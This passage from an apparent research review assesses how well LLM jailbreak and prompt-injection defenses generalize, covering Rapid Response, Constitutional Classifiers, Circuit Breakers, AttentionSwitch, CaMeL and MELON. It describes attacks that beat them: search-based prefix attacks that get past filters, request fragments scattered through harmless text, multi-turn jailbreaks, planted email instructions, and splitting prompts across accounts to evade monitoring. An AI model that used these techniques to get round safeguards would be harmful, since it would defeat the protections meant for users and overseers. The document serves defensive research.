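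Reusing a test weakens its guarantee, even if the developer only learns yes or no each time. In a companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues show that after k such answers, the upper limit on the chance of a misleading result can be 2^k times as high. If a bad patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a fresh test, the limit is about 3% after five answers. After ten, it exceeds 100% and no longer guarantees anything. A developer should therefore save at least one attacker for a single final test.

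Gray Swan gave the developers in its competition the attacks that had beaten their models. These attacks should help the developers build better patches, but once they train on them, they need new attacks to test the result. The organisers plan to hold competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models.

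## Which defenses depend less on the attacker they were built against?

A developer can get better attacks to train on by resetting the attacker, keeping a hall of fame, training with many defenders, or using ensemble adversarial training. Other defenses rely less on attacks. They turn each known attack into many variants, train filters from written rules, change how the model processes harmful requests, or limit what the model can do after an attack succeeds. The last approach depends least on the wording of the attack, but it protects against prompt injections, not jailbreaks.

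### Widening a few observed attacks

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumes that some attacks will always get through. When a developer notices a new jailbreak, a language model summarises the attack's strategy and writes up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful goals. The developer then trains a filter on these imitations and on harmless prompts. The filter checks each prompt before it reaches the target model.

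The tests covered six kinds of attack, including PAIR, encoded requests, and conversations that escalate gradually. After training on one example of each kind, the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds. It cut the rate by 93.6% on variants left out of training, for a transfer ratio of about 0.94. For one variant, the filter trained on two simple codes and was tested on Morse code. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly.

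When the researchers trained the filter on the observed examples alone, the average attack success rate was about 12%, compared with 1.3% when they added the imitations.

But all the test attacks came from families used to train the filter. Peng and colleagues did not train it on five families and test it on the sixth, so the results don't show how it would handle a new kind of attack. They also used fixed sets of test attacks, and an attacker who could search for ways past the updated filter might do better.

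A more basic problem is that the method can respond only after an attack succeeds. Peng and colleagues accept that this may be inadequate if one harmful reply could cause great damage, and they expect the method to work better when each failure does little harm. A key question for them is therefore whether misuse takes a long series of exchanges or only a few, but they say researchers don't yet know enough about how misuse happens to answer it. If a criminal needs 50 answers and the developer blocks the jailbreak after ten, the criminal has to find another way to get the other 40. Rewards for reporting jailbreaks could also help developers learn of new ones before anyone misuses them. The defense therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices a new attack, as well as on how well the filter generalizes.

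### Training filters from written rules

Anthropic's approach starts with a description of the harm. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted topics in ordinary language. For example, the list forbids buying restricted chemicals but allows explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies on both kinds of topic, which the researchers use to train two filters. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the reply as the protected model produces it and can stop it partway through.

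Known attacks still influence the training. The researchers translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite some in the style of existing jailbreaks. They also have a model write new attacks from descriptions of known techniques.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten of Anthropic's questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in detail. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of the jailbreaks they reported drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

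An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5% on attacks that used techniques absent from its training. The researchers chose the filters' thresholds based on performance against jailbreaks made the same way as these attacks, so this result may be slightly too favorable.

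Anthropic's public announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a further trial in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants had done so by the end of the seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic notes that it left the filters unchanged throughout the trial, whereas in real use it could have updated them as soon as it noticed a successful method. An automatic grader also told participants whether their answers were detailed enough, which a real attacker would find hard to judge.

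*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's successor. Attackers had beaten the original filters by scattering pieces of a request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The new filter therefore reads the prompt and the reply together. To save computing, a simple formula called a linear probe first checks the target model's internal activity and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter.

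The table shows how the design developed. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost, relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
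| One filter for both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Linear probe, then a larger filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. Even so, if attempts are independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The trials can also miss weaknesses. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

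An attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking poses the most serious challenge to these filters. It repeatedly adjusts a piece of text at the start of the prompt, using only the system's responses, until the filters let the prompt through. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it and other jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed filters with 25 harmful biology prompts. Most of the others almost never got past the filters, but this one succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on three models. It also left the models nearly as capable, lowering their scores on scientific tests by less than 5%.

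Training from rules therefore left the filters with the same weakness as many patched models, an attacker that can search.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, because a filter that judges each exchange separately will struggle to stop the attack. The recommendation is reasonable, since this kind of search has to send many related prompts. But an attacker could spread the prompts across several accounts, so the monitoring would need adaptive testing too.

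Some recent systems have held up well in broader tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) reports many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whether testers combined techniques at random or with expert guidance. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The tests covered whole systems, so the results don't show how much of the protection came from filters and how much from the models' training.

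### Changing what happens inside the model

Jailbreaks with very different wording may have similar effects inside a model. If so, a developer could train against those effects without collecting every wording.

*Latent adversarial training*, which researchers applied to language models in 2024, adapts the training goal used for image classifiers:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, h(x) + δ, y) ].

In this version, x is a harmful request, y is a refusal, and h(x) is the model's internal activity at some stage of processing the request. The attack adds a change δ to that activity instead of altering the prompt. This gives the developer a precise set of allowed changes, which no one has defined for text. But nobody knows whether that set includes the changes real jailbreaks cause. If ε is too small, some jailbreaks will fall outside the set, and if ε is too large, training may damage the model's normal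 abilities.

*Circuit Breakers*, also from 2024, trains a model on harmful text to push its internal activity away from its original direction. On ordinary conversations, the training penalises any change in that activity. The model should then stop writing coherently when it starts to produce something harmful, however the user asked for it.

Neither method has held up well. Peng and colleagues note that attackers publicly broke the method behind Circuit Breakers within hours of its release. In the tests described earlier, a trained attacker later defeated it on every request. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues found that people who spread their attacks over several turns of conversation beat both kinds of model much more often than automated attacks did.

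Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, make a much smaller change. Language models contain many attention heads, components that decide which earlier words matter for the current one. The method leaves the model's weights alone and learns which 20% of the heads to adjust and by how much. It multiplies the output of each chosen head by

α = exp[λ · tanh(w·q/√d + b)].

The vector q is the head's query at that point in the prompt, which helps determine which tokens the head attends to, and d is the length of q. Training determines w and b. In the experiments, λ is ln 5, which keeps the multiplier between 0.2 and 5, so the method can weaken or strengthen a head but never switch it off.

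In one experiment, researchers trained a defense on just 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless ones, with no jailbreaks. Across five open models and nine kinds of attack, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 28.8% to 3.6%. ASR fell by 93% for plain requests, which were one of the nine kinds, and by 87% for the other eight, a transfer ratio of about 0.94.

The choice of training attack made little difference. Training only on human-written jailbreaks gave an average rejection rate of 98.3%, and training only on GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find text that weakens refusals, gave 97.2%. This is good evidence that the defense wasn't relying on the surface features of one attack, at least for these nine kinds.

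But the attacks in those tests were fixed prompts, not adapted to the defense. In a separate test, Obidov and colleagues used GCG and PAIR to search for attacks on models protected the same way, again with only plain harmful requests in training. Averaging their results over the five models gives these ASRs.

| Attack | Unprotected models | Protected models, fixed prompts | Protected models, new search |
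|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.5% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| PAIR | 51.1% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

When the two attacks searched against the defense, they succeeded two and a half to three times as often as the fixed prompts did. The defense still stopped 64% of the attacks that would have succeeded on unprotected models, which lowers the transfer ratio to about 0.7. Results varied by model, and on Llama 3.1 8B the defense reduced PAIR's success rate only from 28.5% to 21.7%.

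The defense has only minor drawbacks. The protected models refused 10.3% of harmless requests that sounded risky, compared with 8.6% for the unprotected ones, and took about 3% longer to reply. By contrast, models given ordinary fine-tuning on a mixed set of 30 examples rejected about 96% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 25% of harmless requests.

A sceptic could object that GCG and PAIR are general-purpose attacks, and that nobody has yet designed one specifically for this defense. Circuit Breakers also looked strong until researchers trained an attacker against it. However, Obidov and colleagues did run a search against their own defense, and the defense kept most of its benefit. They tested only models with at most 27 billion weights, so its value on the largest models is unknown.

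### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The defenses described so far all depend on a neural network recognising an attack or reacting to it safely. An alternative for prompt injection is to assume that an attack will fool the model, and to use ordinary software to limit the damage.

How well a defense holds up against new attackers depends partly on whether anything outside the model enforces it. Spotlighting marks which parts of a prompt to trust, but nothing forces the model to respect the marks. *The Attacker Moves Second* found that standard fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this kind of defense, while its adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

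CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), enforces the separation in software. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a budget to the address in a colleague's email:

1. A first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the address, send the budget.
2. A second model reads the email and returns the address. It has no access to tools.
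3. A program that runs these steps records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before sending anything, the program checks a rule, such as one that allows budgets to go only to staff.

If the email contains a planted instruction to delete files, the program can't carry it out because it has no step that deletes files. If the email contains a false address planted by the attacker, the agent may try to use it, but the rule blocks the message or asks the user to confirm. The protection works the same way however persuasive the planted text is, so better wording doesn't help the attacker.

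On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its protections on, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a much smaller loss than the PIGuard filter caused in the tests described earlier, though the set-ups differed.

Later designs vary the same idea. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels data by how trustworthy and how secret it is, and software checks the labels before the agent acts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes simpler options, such as fixing the agent's plan before it reads any outside material. Each option protects the agent but makes it less flexible.

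That loss of flexibility is the main objection. A user may want an agent to follow the instructions in an email, but the first model can't plan those steps without seeing the email. The rules also can't stop an attacker from planting false information on a web page, so an agent asked to summarise the page may repeat it. Supporters can reply that a false summary is less dangerous than an agent that sends out private files, and that the agent can ask the user to approve unusual steps. But people who see too many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

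Defenses that only watch an agent's actions have worked less well than those that limit them. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same action both times, MELON flags the action as caused by outside text. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. MELON therefore depended partly on secrecy, whereas CaMeL's rules should hold even if the attacker has read them.

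### What the developer still has to predict

All of these defenses depend to some extent on the attacker, because each relies on a prediction about what attackers will want or be able to do.

| Defense | What the developer has to get right | What could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid Response | How soon someone will notice a new kind of attack | A kind of attack that nobody has reported |
| Constitutional Classifiers | Which topics are dangerous, and how people might disguise them | Harm on a topic without a rule, or a search against the filters |
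| Latent adversarial training, Circuit Breakers and AttentionSwitch | Which examples of harm to train on, and which internal changes to make or resist | A prompt whose internal effects differ from those in training |
| CaMeL | Whom to trust, and what each tool may do | A harmful request from the user, or an action the rules wrongly allow |

The choice of topics can matter as much as the choice of attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that expert-guided testing found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In every other area, testing found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. This would be expected if the developer had strengthened defenses only against biological misuse, but the results don't show what changed between the two models.

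Testers therefore need to hold out harmful goals as well as attack methods. For a filter trained from rules, they could choose a topic that no rule mentions but that is close to the forbidden ones. For a system like CaMeL, finding more persuasive wording is mostly wasted effort, and testers would learn more by looking for damaging actions that its rules permit.
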